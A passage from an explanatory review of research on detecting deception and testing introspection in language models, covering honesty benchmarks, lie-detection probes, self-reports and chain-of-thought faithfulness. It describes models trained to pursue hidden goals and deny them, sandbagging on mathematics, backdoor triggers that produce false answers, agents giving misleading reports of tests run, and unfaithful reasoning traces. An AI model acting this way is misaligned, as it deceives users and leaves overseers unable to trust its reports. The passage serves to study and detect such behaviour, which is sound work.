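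It can also be unclear whether a model has asserted anything. One prompt contains a draft with the false claim that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter, and the model has to continue it. MASK's judge classified the continuation as committing the model to nothing. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that Jev, another model used as a judge, classified it as a lie. By MASK's standard, Jev wrongly flagged 13 replies to such drafts, and 11 of these were disagreements over whether the model had asserted anything. Human judges would also disagree about whether a ghostwriter who extends a client's false claim is lying.

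A prompt may even change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped a role from MASK after one request to stop role-playing.

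### Why it is hard to collect examples of deception

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that nobody yet has enough clear examples of it.

Much deceptive behaviour has a simpler explanation than an intent to deceive. A stick insect deceives birds with the shape of its body, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may seem to have tricked its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by seeing whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting from habit.

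Researchers can run similar tests on models by changing what the listener seems to know, and Smith and colleagues think such tests are often necessary. Suppose someone trains a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model may have learned that the right answer is different when Alice asks, without aiming to influence what she believes.

In another example, a user asked for a single-letter answer to a question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help him build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, often gave the wrong letter, then often went on to say that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. A researcher could easily label the wrong answer as deception, but a model that was trying to fool the user probably wouldn't have told him what it was doing.

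Smith and colleagues consider the easier task of detecting any statement that the model believes is false, whatever its purpose. Examples of such statements are easier to produce, and a detector could still catch a strategic deceiver's lies. Role-play and changing beliefs would remain problems, because we would still have to decide whether a line in a story counts as a falsehood and whether the model still believes what it said under neutral conditions.

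### Probes for knowing falsehoods

Researchers took up this target in October 2026. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on activations to recognise knowing falsehoods. They say that a model believes a claim if any of these holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the claim, such as a tool result that states it.
- The model makes the claim with high probability when the researchers remove some pressure from the prompt, and they would expect its training to make it deny the claim under that pressure.
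- The model did well in training on text that it could predict well only by treating the claim as true.

The second condition is close to MASK's procedure, but the first can give the wrong result. In the experiment with the rigged tool, Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have reported its own correct answer instead of the tool's wrong one. If the tool's result counts as clear evidence, the first condition implies that Opus believed the wrong answer and that its correct answer was a knowing falsehood.

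Hollinsworth and colleagues rely mostly on the first condition in training, because it lets them label a conversation from the text alone. They collected 163,016 conversations, exactly half of which contain a knowing falsehood. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" After a false answer, "Yes" is a second falsehood and "No" is a confession. To test a new statement, they add a similar question, supply each reply, and compare the probe's readings.

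The harder test is whether the probes also work when the text doesn't reveal the lie. The researchers tested this on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these versions can deny the same goal in the same words when only one is lying. A monitor that reads only the conversation can't distinguish them, but a probe might, because their activations can differ.

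Results are given as AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsehood higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 50%. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight versions, 81% and 83% on two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 63% on one trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose.

The probe did best on a model that secretly steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. It caught 94% of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones, so a lie was 47 times as likely to be flagged as an honest denial. If half of all denials are lies, a flagged denial has a 98% chance of being a lie. If only one in a hundred is a lie, that chance falls to about 32%.

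The same model behaved normally with customers on the free tier, and also denied having the goal when they asked. The probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, the probe is reading the current character's belief, and a test on free customers wouldn't reveal what business customers face.

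These results partly answer the objection that MASK's beliefs are only more answers. The probes distinguished honest and dishonest uses of the same words, which no comparison of the words could do. But researchers still chose the training labels from text and decided which beliefs the test models had. When the probe failed on the mathematics model, they concluded that the model probably didn't believe it had the hidden goal in that setting. There is some evidence for this, since the score rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. However, if a failed detection can count as evidence that the model had no belief to detect, the claim that the probe detects beliefs becomes hard to refute.

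The probes didn't clearly beat a simpler method. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method scored a median of 91.3% across the eight models, against 90.8% for the researchers' new probe. So a model can deny its goal while giving confession a slightly higher probability than it would if the denial were true. The method wouldn't work on a model whose training had removed this difference.

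Success also depends on how researchers build the detector. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie, according to the summary in *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026). Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of their eight models from *Did you lie?*, and their probes, trained on far more varied data, did well on most of them.

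A model's activations also affect whether it lies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that pushing Llama 3.3 70B's activations in a direction associated with honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the same model was honest on 24.7% of the examples and lied on 44.9%, so the 53.6% probably includes evasions as well as honest answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model evading the question more often.

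### Belief and confidence in a false answer

A person can defend a claim firmly without believing it. Asad and colleagues asked models to rate, along with each answer, how likely the answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The researchers call these ratings belief and commitment, though they accept that the first is only a reported belief.

They tested three open models in situations that sometimes encouraged deception without asking for a falsehood, including 334 examples from MASK. A monitoring model classified each response as deceptive or not, based on the reasoning and the answer. On the MASK examples, it flagged 27% of responses from Qwen3-32B, 22% from GLM-4.7-Flash and 8% from GPT-OSS-20B. These percentages aren't MASK scores, which are based on comparing answers under different conditions.

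When the models were deceptive, they tended to report more commitment than belief. Low reported belief identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for falsehoods, and up to 0.89 when it hadn't. The belief ratings stayed low when the researchers showed the model its answer in a new conversation, without the original instruction. The models evidently gave misleading answers but were fairly candid when asked about them, much as OpenAI's model was when it confessed.

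A user who sees only the answer gets no such warning. Asad and colleagues showed participants pairs of deceptive answers, and in 78% of cases participants said they would be more likely to follow the answer with the higher commitment rating. Prompts and further training could also raise commitment without a matching rise in reported belief.

The method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely after a trigger, such as a woman's name in the message. These models gave false answers and then rated them as probably true. The ratings can't show whether the models lied both times or whether the trigger changed what they represented as true, as Smith and colleagues suggested for the model that misleads Alice.

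### Falsehoods on ordinary prompts

Most of these tests give the model a reason to lie. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception when the prompt gives no such reason. They gave 16 models made-up lists of who can contact whom, with rules for passing messages along, and asked whether one person could reach another.

They treated a model's answer to an easy question as its belief and its answer to a related harder one as its expression. Their behaviour score is the probability that the model gets the hard question wrong and the easy one right in the same conversation. Their intention score measures whether errors lean one way, by comparing accuracy on questions whose answer is yes with accuracy on equally difficult questions whose answer is no:

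intention score = log(accuracy when the answer is yes ÷ accuracy when the answer is no)

Wu and colleagues also reverse the wording of the questions to cancel out any bias toward answering "yes". For most models, both scores rose together as the questions got harder, and larger models didn't consistently do better. They consider high values on both strong evidence of deception, though they admit that neither score is enough alone.

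A model could score high on both measures simply because it lacks ability. Suppose it loses track of long chains and then tends to assume that the people are connected. It might get 95% of the hard questions right when they are connected and 40% when they aren't, which gives an intention score of log(0.95 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.87. If it answers every easy question correctly, its behaviour score on the unconnected cases is 0.6. Yet it may have believed every answer it gave.

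To show that the model's answers to the hard questions are lies, researchers would need evidence that it had worked out the right answers to those same questions. The same difficulty arose with the altered theorems, because a model that couldn't see the flaw couldn't have been hiding it.

### True statements that mislead

MASK and the probes both look for false statements and, by design, exclude true statements that mislead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts misleading outputs by how they mislead. Fabrication presents false content, omission leaves out something relevant, and pragmatic distortion uses technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. "The tests I ran pass" can be a pragmatic distortion.

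Shi and colleagues examined 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for fabrication, while 18% test for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, through misdirection in a game, replies that endorse a user's framing, and unethical persuasion, but none makes it the main subject. So a developer could learn very little from even a perfect score about whether an agent's true reports will mislead her. Some of the 40 honest replies in the invented count could have misled a listener as badly as the 24 lies.

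The gap exists because false implicatures are harder to test for than lies. Researchers can test for a lie by comparing a statement with a belief, but for a false implicature they also need to know what a reader would conclude. They could find out by showing developers the agent's report and asking how many of the ten tests they think the agent ran. If most say ten, and the agent answers "three" when asked neutrally, then the report was misleading and the agent had the information to prevent the misunderstanding. Finding out whether the agent foresaw it would take another test.

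A developer with a probe could ask the agent directly, "Did you run all ten tests?" The agent would then have to admit the omission, evade the question, or say something false, and the probe can detect a false answer. But the developer has to suspect the omission before she can ask about it.

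## Asking the model about its own states

The developer's question "Did you run all ten tests?" is about something the agent did, and the developer can check the answer against a log of its commands. "How sure are you that the fix works?" is about the agent's own state. If the agent replies that it is very sure, and a probe for knowing falsehoods detects none, that shows at most that the agent believes it is very sure. That belief could still be wrong, just as a man can sincerely deny being angry when everyone else in the room can tell that he is.

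### People who are sincere and wrong

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of such mistakes in a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

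In another study, people memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as which detergent came to mind. Some pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", were meant to prompt a particular answer, in this case Tide. These pairs doubled how often people gave the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. People hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

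Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people infer their reasons from common ideas about why anyone chooses anything. Better knitting is a plausible reason for preferring a stocking, unlike its position on a table. Outsiders who guessed at people's reasons gave much the same answers as the people themselves, so having made the choice seemed to give no advantage in explaining it.

Their claim was mainly about the causes of judgements. They allowed that people know their own sensations, emotions and plans better than an observer does. We can't assume even that about a language model. Its explanation of how it reached an answer is the closest parallel to the shoppers' reasons, but a statement like "I'm fairly sure" is open to similar doubt.

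### What counts as introspection?

A model's training text contains many descriptions people have written of their own minds. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can learn from these descriptions to act as if it introspects, whether or not it does. Researchers have proposed several definitions of introspection meant to distinguish it from imitation.

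*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) gives the least demanding definition of introspection. It requires a model to describe an internal state or mechanism accurately, through a causal process that links the state to the description. Their example is the sampling temperature, a setting that affects how often the software picks unlikely tokens. When they asked Google's Gemini to estimate its temperature, it replied that it did "not have a specific sampling temperature", although the software was using one. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. A correct answer counts as introspection under this definition, because the temperature influenced the sentence and the sentence influenced the answer.

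Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature, then wakes her and shows her the thermometer. If she reads it and says she has a fever, a causal process links her state to her report, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. They add, citing Nisbett and Wilson, that it needn't be perfectly reliable.

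They also repeated the elephant test on four GPT and Gemini models, asking for sentences that were factual, crazy or neither. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than guessing.

This is good evidence against the elephant method, but temperature is an odd state to test. The software applies it after the model has computed its scores, so it can affect the model's activations only through the tokens already chosen. A model could therefore have excellent access to its activations and still fail the test.

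Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, requires a report to meet four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model, not through text it has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: before or while it reports the state, the model represents the fact that it is in that state. An urge to say a word isn't enough.

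The definitions disagree about particular cases:

| Case | Causal link | Privileged access | Lindsey's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model says it is a transformer (the usual design for language models) because its developers trained it to say so | No | No | Fails grounding |
| It infers a high temperature, correctly, from its own crazy sentence | Yes | No | Fails internality |
| Researchers push its activations towards "love". Asked what it is thinking about, it says "love" | Yes | Arguably | May fail metacognitive representation |
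| After the same push, it says that it notices an unexpected thought, and that the thought is about love | Yes | Arguably | May meet all four |

The first three criteria are useful to someone who only wants evidence about a model's internal states. If a model says "love" only when its activations have shifted towards that concept, the word is some evidence about those activations, even if the model just had an urge to say it. The fourth criterion matters when the model reports more than a topic. An urge to say "error" leaves the model's attitude unclear, whereas "I think line four is wrong" expresses a judgement.

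### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

If a model has access to its own states that outsiders lack, it should predict its own behavior better than they can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this with hypothetical questions. For example, they might ask a model whether it would give an even number if asked to continue "1, 4, 6", then give it the sequence in a separate conversation and check. Other questions were about the second character of its reply, or whether it would choose the option that made more money.

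Without special training, the models did about as well at predicting their own behaviour as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. They then changed a model's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change, and its predictions moved towards its new behaviour.

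The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write. It is also unclear what explains the advantage. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked about. For example, to predict whether it would give an even number, it would compute the number and check. An exact copy of the model could do the same, and neither would need to represent anything about its own states.

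The choice of outsider matters too, because Llama and GPT-4o are quite different models, and a close relative of Llama might have predicted it much better. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked at this in 2025 using judgements about language. A model gives every sentence a probability, so researchers can compare its judgements about sentences, such as whether they are grammatical, with the probabilities it assigns them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) attributes any apparent advantage largely to some models being similar to each other.

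Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and thinks this ability comes from access to what they have learned. But he doesn't think it shows that they are aware of their own processing.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey's main experiment tests grounding directly. The researcher changes a model's activations, leaves the text alone, and sees whether the model's report changes.

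To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations as it read "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the pattern for one of 50 words to its activations. He counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, identified the injected thought correctly, and said that there was one before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have discovered the thought by reading its own answer.

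Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with injections at the best layer and strength. The ordinary versions of the Claude models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials in which nothing was injected. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

A correct report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, while the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, a correct report would be 0.20 ÷ 0.03, or nearly 7 times, as likely with the injected thought as without it. Someone who initially thought an injection was 50% likely would raise that estimate to about 87% after a correct report, and lower it to about 45% if Opus made no such report.

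The prompt made a big difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without. Only two of its 50 replies to injections seemed to show any awareness of what he had injected. In one of the stranger failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

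In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model to name the word that came to mind when it read a sentence unrelated to bread, but he wrote the answer himself, as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant it if he had injected the pattern for "bread" while it read the sentence. Injecting the pattern afterwards didn't have this effect, so the model's reply evidently depended on its internal state before the answer appeared.

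It also made up a reason for thinking of bread, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained why they had thought of Tide. So part of a self-report can depend on an internal state while the rest is made up. Opus 4.1's descriptions of injected thoughts as feeling "overly intense" or artificial may also be made up, as Lindsey acknowledges.

### Noticing that something is odd

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues (2026) accept that models can detect injections, but ask whether a model that does so represents its own state or is just sensitive to irregularities, which it then reports. A smoke alarm, for comparison, responds to smoke without representing that it is responding to smoke.

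In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment many times on open models. The models were better at detecting that something had happened than at identifying it, and their wrong guesses were often common words. Their answers depended heavily on the prompt, though some evidence of introspection remained after the controls.

But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model's answers did carry information about which concept they had injected. They removed the injection before asking about it, and had the model answer with a number from a freshly shuffled list of concepts, so a tendency to say "dust" wouldn't help it choose the right number.

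In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. They gave the model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model then had to answer with the label of the altered word or "none", so no one needed to interpret its reply. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, three open models found the right word 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for picking a word at random. The researchers had kept the concepts that were easiest to locate in earlier trials, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general.

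The researchers then replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, with outputs from runs with or without an injection. About 3% to 4% of the heads, in the middle layers, influenced whether the model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which word it named. When the middle-layer heads' outputs came from an injection at one word and the later heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the model usually named the latter word. When the researchers replaced the middle-layer heads' outputs with those from a run with no injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the later heads' outputs still carried the injection's location.

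So a model can have the information it needs to report a change and still deny it. How readily it reports one also depends on things unrelated to its state. When the digits 0 to 9 were in order, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly named a word in 30% of the trials without an injection. When the digits were shuffled, it did so in about 87%, which made its claim that something had changed almost worthless as evidence of an injection.

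In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examine how much a model's ability to locate a change in its own activations shows about introspection. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in partly trained versions of an open model, OLMo 3 32B, and compared how often the model and a simple trained probe identified the altered sentence. Early in pre-training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the same as guessing. By the end of training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Altering the activations at the seventh layer instead of the first cut the model's score to 37.7%.

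The probe found the sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model may learn to report it without any general ability to examine itself. The study doesn't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. But the model's high score gives little reason to trust its reports of doubts or goals that leave no such trace.

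### Asking can disturb the answer

Injected states are artificial. To study a model's ordinary states, researchers usually ask it for a rating, such as how happy it is on a scale from 0 to 9. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether such ratings match the states they are meant to measure.

The researchers trained probes for four states in eight open models: happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, and impulsive or planning. Each model then held 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its state, but did not keep the question in the conversation. They took probe readings over the model's last reply before the question and again at the start of its answer.

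Where ratings and probes agreed at all, the probe's reading before the question explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading after it. Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of their own happiness rose while the happiness probe's readings fell. Asking the question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with letting the conversation continue.

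A question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far, so the mention of feelings wasn't the cause. Both questions interrupted the conversation and asked for a single digit, and perhaps any such interruption would have the same effect. The model's answer may therefore be accurate about its state after the question changed it, but not about its state before.

When the researchers pushed a model's activations along the probe's direction for a state, the model's rating of that state moved the right way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32. In the rest, the answer to a question like "how interested are you?" was more strongly associated with the probe for another state. So a self-report can be affected by the state it describes and still be a poor measure of it. Larger models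 did no better, though the largest had only 27 billion parameters (weights).

### Learning to report

Developers don't normally train a model to describe its activations accurately, because the training data contains no correct descriptions of them. Two studies from October 2026 examined whether models can develop this ability anyway, and whether developers can teach it.

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines, and secret weights determine how much he cares about noise, price and three other features. The training data included the right choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature.

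The weights were random so that the model couldn't guess them from common sense, as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders did. Most people like quiet washing machines, for example, so a model could say "I cared about noise" on that basis alone. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the secret weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had become much better at describing its choices, although nobody had trained it to do so.

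The information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network between the two stages. Atkinson and colleagues suspect it has to be stored early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. They also estimated how much each part of a set of added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately, compared with 0.08 in models that didn't.

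That may make it possible to check a report without knowing the right answer. But the scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method can't yet confirm that an individual model reports accurately. A low score could also mean that the model reports accurately in some other way. It is also unclear whose preferences these are. The model may have learned a fact about Gregor Samsa and used it both to choose for him and to describe him, as a biographer might, without examining its own decisions.

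*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) tested models with questions about states that occur in their normal operation, where each question had a definite right answer. Some models contain many small networks, called experts, in each layer and send each token to a few of them. A typical question was which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In one model, a random guess would be right one time in 256. Other questions asked what probability the model had given to the next token, or how spread out its predictions had been.

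During training, Geiping took the right answers from the model's own activations and gave less weight to examples the model could get right by remembering the usual answer for a word. Models learned to answer most of these questions, including in free conversation, though one about the share of work given to the leading expert seemed impossible to learn. Because training changes the weights, the right answer to a question sometimes changed too, and the models' reports then mostly matched the new state. When two experts were nearly tied for the lead, the model could name one of them but couldn't tell which had won.

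He compares this ability to proprioception, our sense of where our limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection. You can look to see whether your arm is raised, but it is much harder to check whether you are sad.

### "I'm fairly sure"

Confidence lies somewhere between the two, because researchers can check whether the model was right. If a model says it is 80% sure of each of 100 proofs and is right about 80 of them, it is well calibrated. But because it gives the same figure for every proof, the student can't use that figure to tell whether the model is wrong about hers. She needs its confidence to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

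Even then the number might not come from introspection. The model may have lowered its confidence because it had learned that long combinatorial proofs are hard to check, and another model reading the same proof could do the same. To find out, researchers could ask a second model to predict whether the first one's verdict is right. If it does equally well, the first model's "I'm fairly sure" contains no information that was available only to the first model. This needn't matter to the student, who wants to know about her proof, but it would matter much more to a developer who uses the statement to find out what the model had noticed.

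There is some evidence that a model can be confident it knows something when it doesn't. Lindsey describes a case study in which the mechanism for recognising whether the model knew about a person or thing seemed separate from the one that retrieved the facts. Such a model could recognise a mathematician's name, say that it knows her theorem, and then fail to recall it. The statement would be sincere, but based on recognising the name rather than knowing the theorem.

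Post-training can also change how sure a model sounds without changing how much it knows. Geiping's questions about token probabilities suggest a partial remedy, which is to train the model on numbers taken from its own computation. This could teach the model to report the probability of the word "correct" accurately, but that probability isn't the model's credence that a proof is correct, for the reasons Keeling and Street gave.

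### "I feel fine"

Statements about feelings are the hardest case, because developers train many models in what to say about them. If a model says "As an AI, I don't have feelings" whatever is happening inside it, the sentence might be true, but it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so gives us no evidence either way. The same applies if a model has learned to say that it is delighted to help regardless of its internal state.

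Ferrara (2026) tested this in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. Earlier work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and harmless sensations. Ferrara pushed the activations along this direction while models from the Llama and Qwen families did neutral tasks, then asked the models whether anything had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing. As a control, he had models answer without the push, after seeing only the text they had written under it.

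The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials. Its standard version always said that nothing had changed. Ferrara had switched the push off before asking in these trials. When he left it on, at about the strength used in the earlier work, models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

Yet a probe reading the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The push also changed what the model did. Given a choice between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction and 16% to 29% under the sadness direction.

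Perhaps "pain" is the wrong name for the state. When the smaller models completed sentences beginning "I feel" under the push, they wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but none that described physical pain. If the state is closer to self-reproach, a model that answered "pain" would have been wrong. That doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-32B said nothing had changed, which was false whatever we call the state.

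Ferrara also tested versions of the models that had been further trained to stop denying feelings. This training moved Qwen's answers towards "a push without emotion", even in trials where he had changed nothing, so it altered the wording without making it depend on the state. Anyone who removes a model's denials to learn about its feelings should expect the same problem, because training a model to stop saying "I have no feelings" doesn't give it a way to detect them.

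### What would make such a report count?

Suppose a chatbot says it finds a conversation upsetting. To treat this as evidence, researchers would first need a way to identify the supposed state without asking, for instance by its tendency to make the model end similar conversations. They would have to measure the state before asking about it, because of what Martorell and Bianchi found.

Researchers could then switch the state on and off while keeping the text the same. If the model said it was upset in 60% of trials with the state and 5% without it, it would be 12 times as likely to say so with the state on. Its report would then raise a 50% probability that the state was present to about 92%. Researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that the state affects everything the model writes. Ferrara did this by asking models under the same intervention to judge the mood of a passage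 by someone else. If the model also judges the passage to be upset, the effect isn't specific to its answers about itself. Researchers could also compare the model's answers with those of an outside model reading the same conversation, since the outside model could often guess from a stream of insults what a polite person would say.

All of this would show that the report carries information about a state that researchers can identify, but it wouldn't settle whether the state feels like anything. People who disagree about machine consciousness could all accept that the push in Ferrara's experiments changed which button the model chose, and still disagree. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some philosophers and psychologists think even human introspection is an elaborate illusion.

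In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed that developers could try to make models' reports about feelings more trustworthy by training models on questions with known answers, in the hope that the skill carries over to questions without known answers. The evidence that it carries over is mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) cites a study in which light training let a model detect injections up to 95.5% of the time and name 71.2% of concepts that weren't in its training, with no false alarms. Ferrara trained small additions to four of his models, and these reported pain, sadness and fear correctly on every new task. But when he tested such additions on states they hadn't been trained on, they mostly reported "nothing" or named a similar state they had learned.

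## Using the written reasoning as evidence

A chatbot asked to check a proof may write several pages of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a verdict. Whether the trace is much better evidence of what the model believes than a one-line verdict depends on what the trace was for, even if reading it feels like watching the model think.

### A step in the computation or a report of it

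Most people can multiply 6 by 7 in their heads but need paper to multiply 4,817 by 3,906. The steps they write down are part of how they get the answer, so if someone secretly changed one, the answer would change too. A note explaining how they knew that 6 × 7 is 42 would only be a report, because they could have written a different note, or none, and still given the same answer.

A model's written chain of thought (CoT) can be part of the computation that produces its answer, or it can be an explanation that plays no part in reaching an answer the model has already settled on. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first "CoT-as-computation" and the second "CoT-as-rationalisation". Writing can contribute to the computation because a model's activations pass through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row without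 writing anything. Once the model has written an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from it.

A trace that the model needs to reach its answer is better evidence because the model can't easily write one thing and use another. Suppose that checking line four of the student's proof takes a long calculation, and the model has to write out an inequality to do it. If it wrote the wrong inequality, the next step would build on the error and the verdict would probably be wrong too. If the model has already reached its verdict, a mistake in the explanation won't affect that verdict, and the model may give a reason that merely sounds plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did with the stockings.

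Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was relying on the reasoning, though it may have relied on other things as well.

Using a trace is also different from reporting its influence afterwards. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers insert a sentence into the trace. The sentence might be an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups have adopted his name, or because he is human and the writer hates humans. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected what the models wrote, but they did not report its influence.

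### Easy questions and hard ones

A model should need its trace more on hard questions than on easy ones. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly ask for facts, and from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems that take several steps. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

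- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately.
- Another model, acting as a monitor, read the trace so far and said which answer it had reached, if any.

On the factual questions, the probe and the forced answer were usually right long before the monitor was. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident of R1's answer before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

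The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement over a trace. A value near 0 means both improved at about the same rate, as they should if the model is working out the answer as it writes. For R1, the value was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the values were 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces lagged behind what the probe could read even on hard questions.

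A model that is 90% sure may still have good reason to go through the options. The trace misleads only if it suggests more doubt than the model has. Boppana and colleagues therefore looked at moments where R1 seemed to reconsider, backtrack or suddenly realise something. These made up 2% of the steps in traces where the probe showed high confidence throughout, and 4.5% in the others. They conclude that such moments are genuine, but the evidence for this is modest. Such a step is 2.25 times as likely in a trace where the model was less sure, so seeing one would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the model was less sure from 50% to 69%. The researchers also found no consistent link between the timing of these moments and shifts in the probe's reading.

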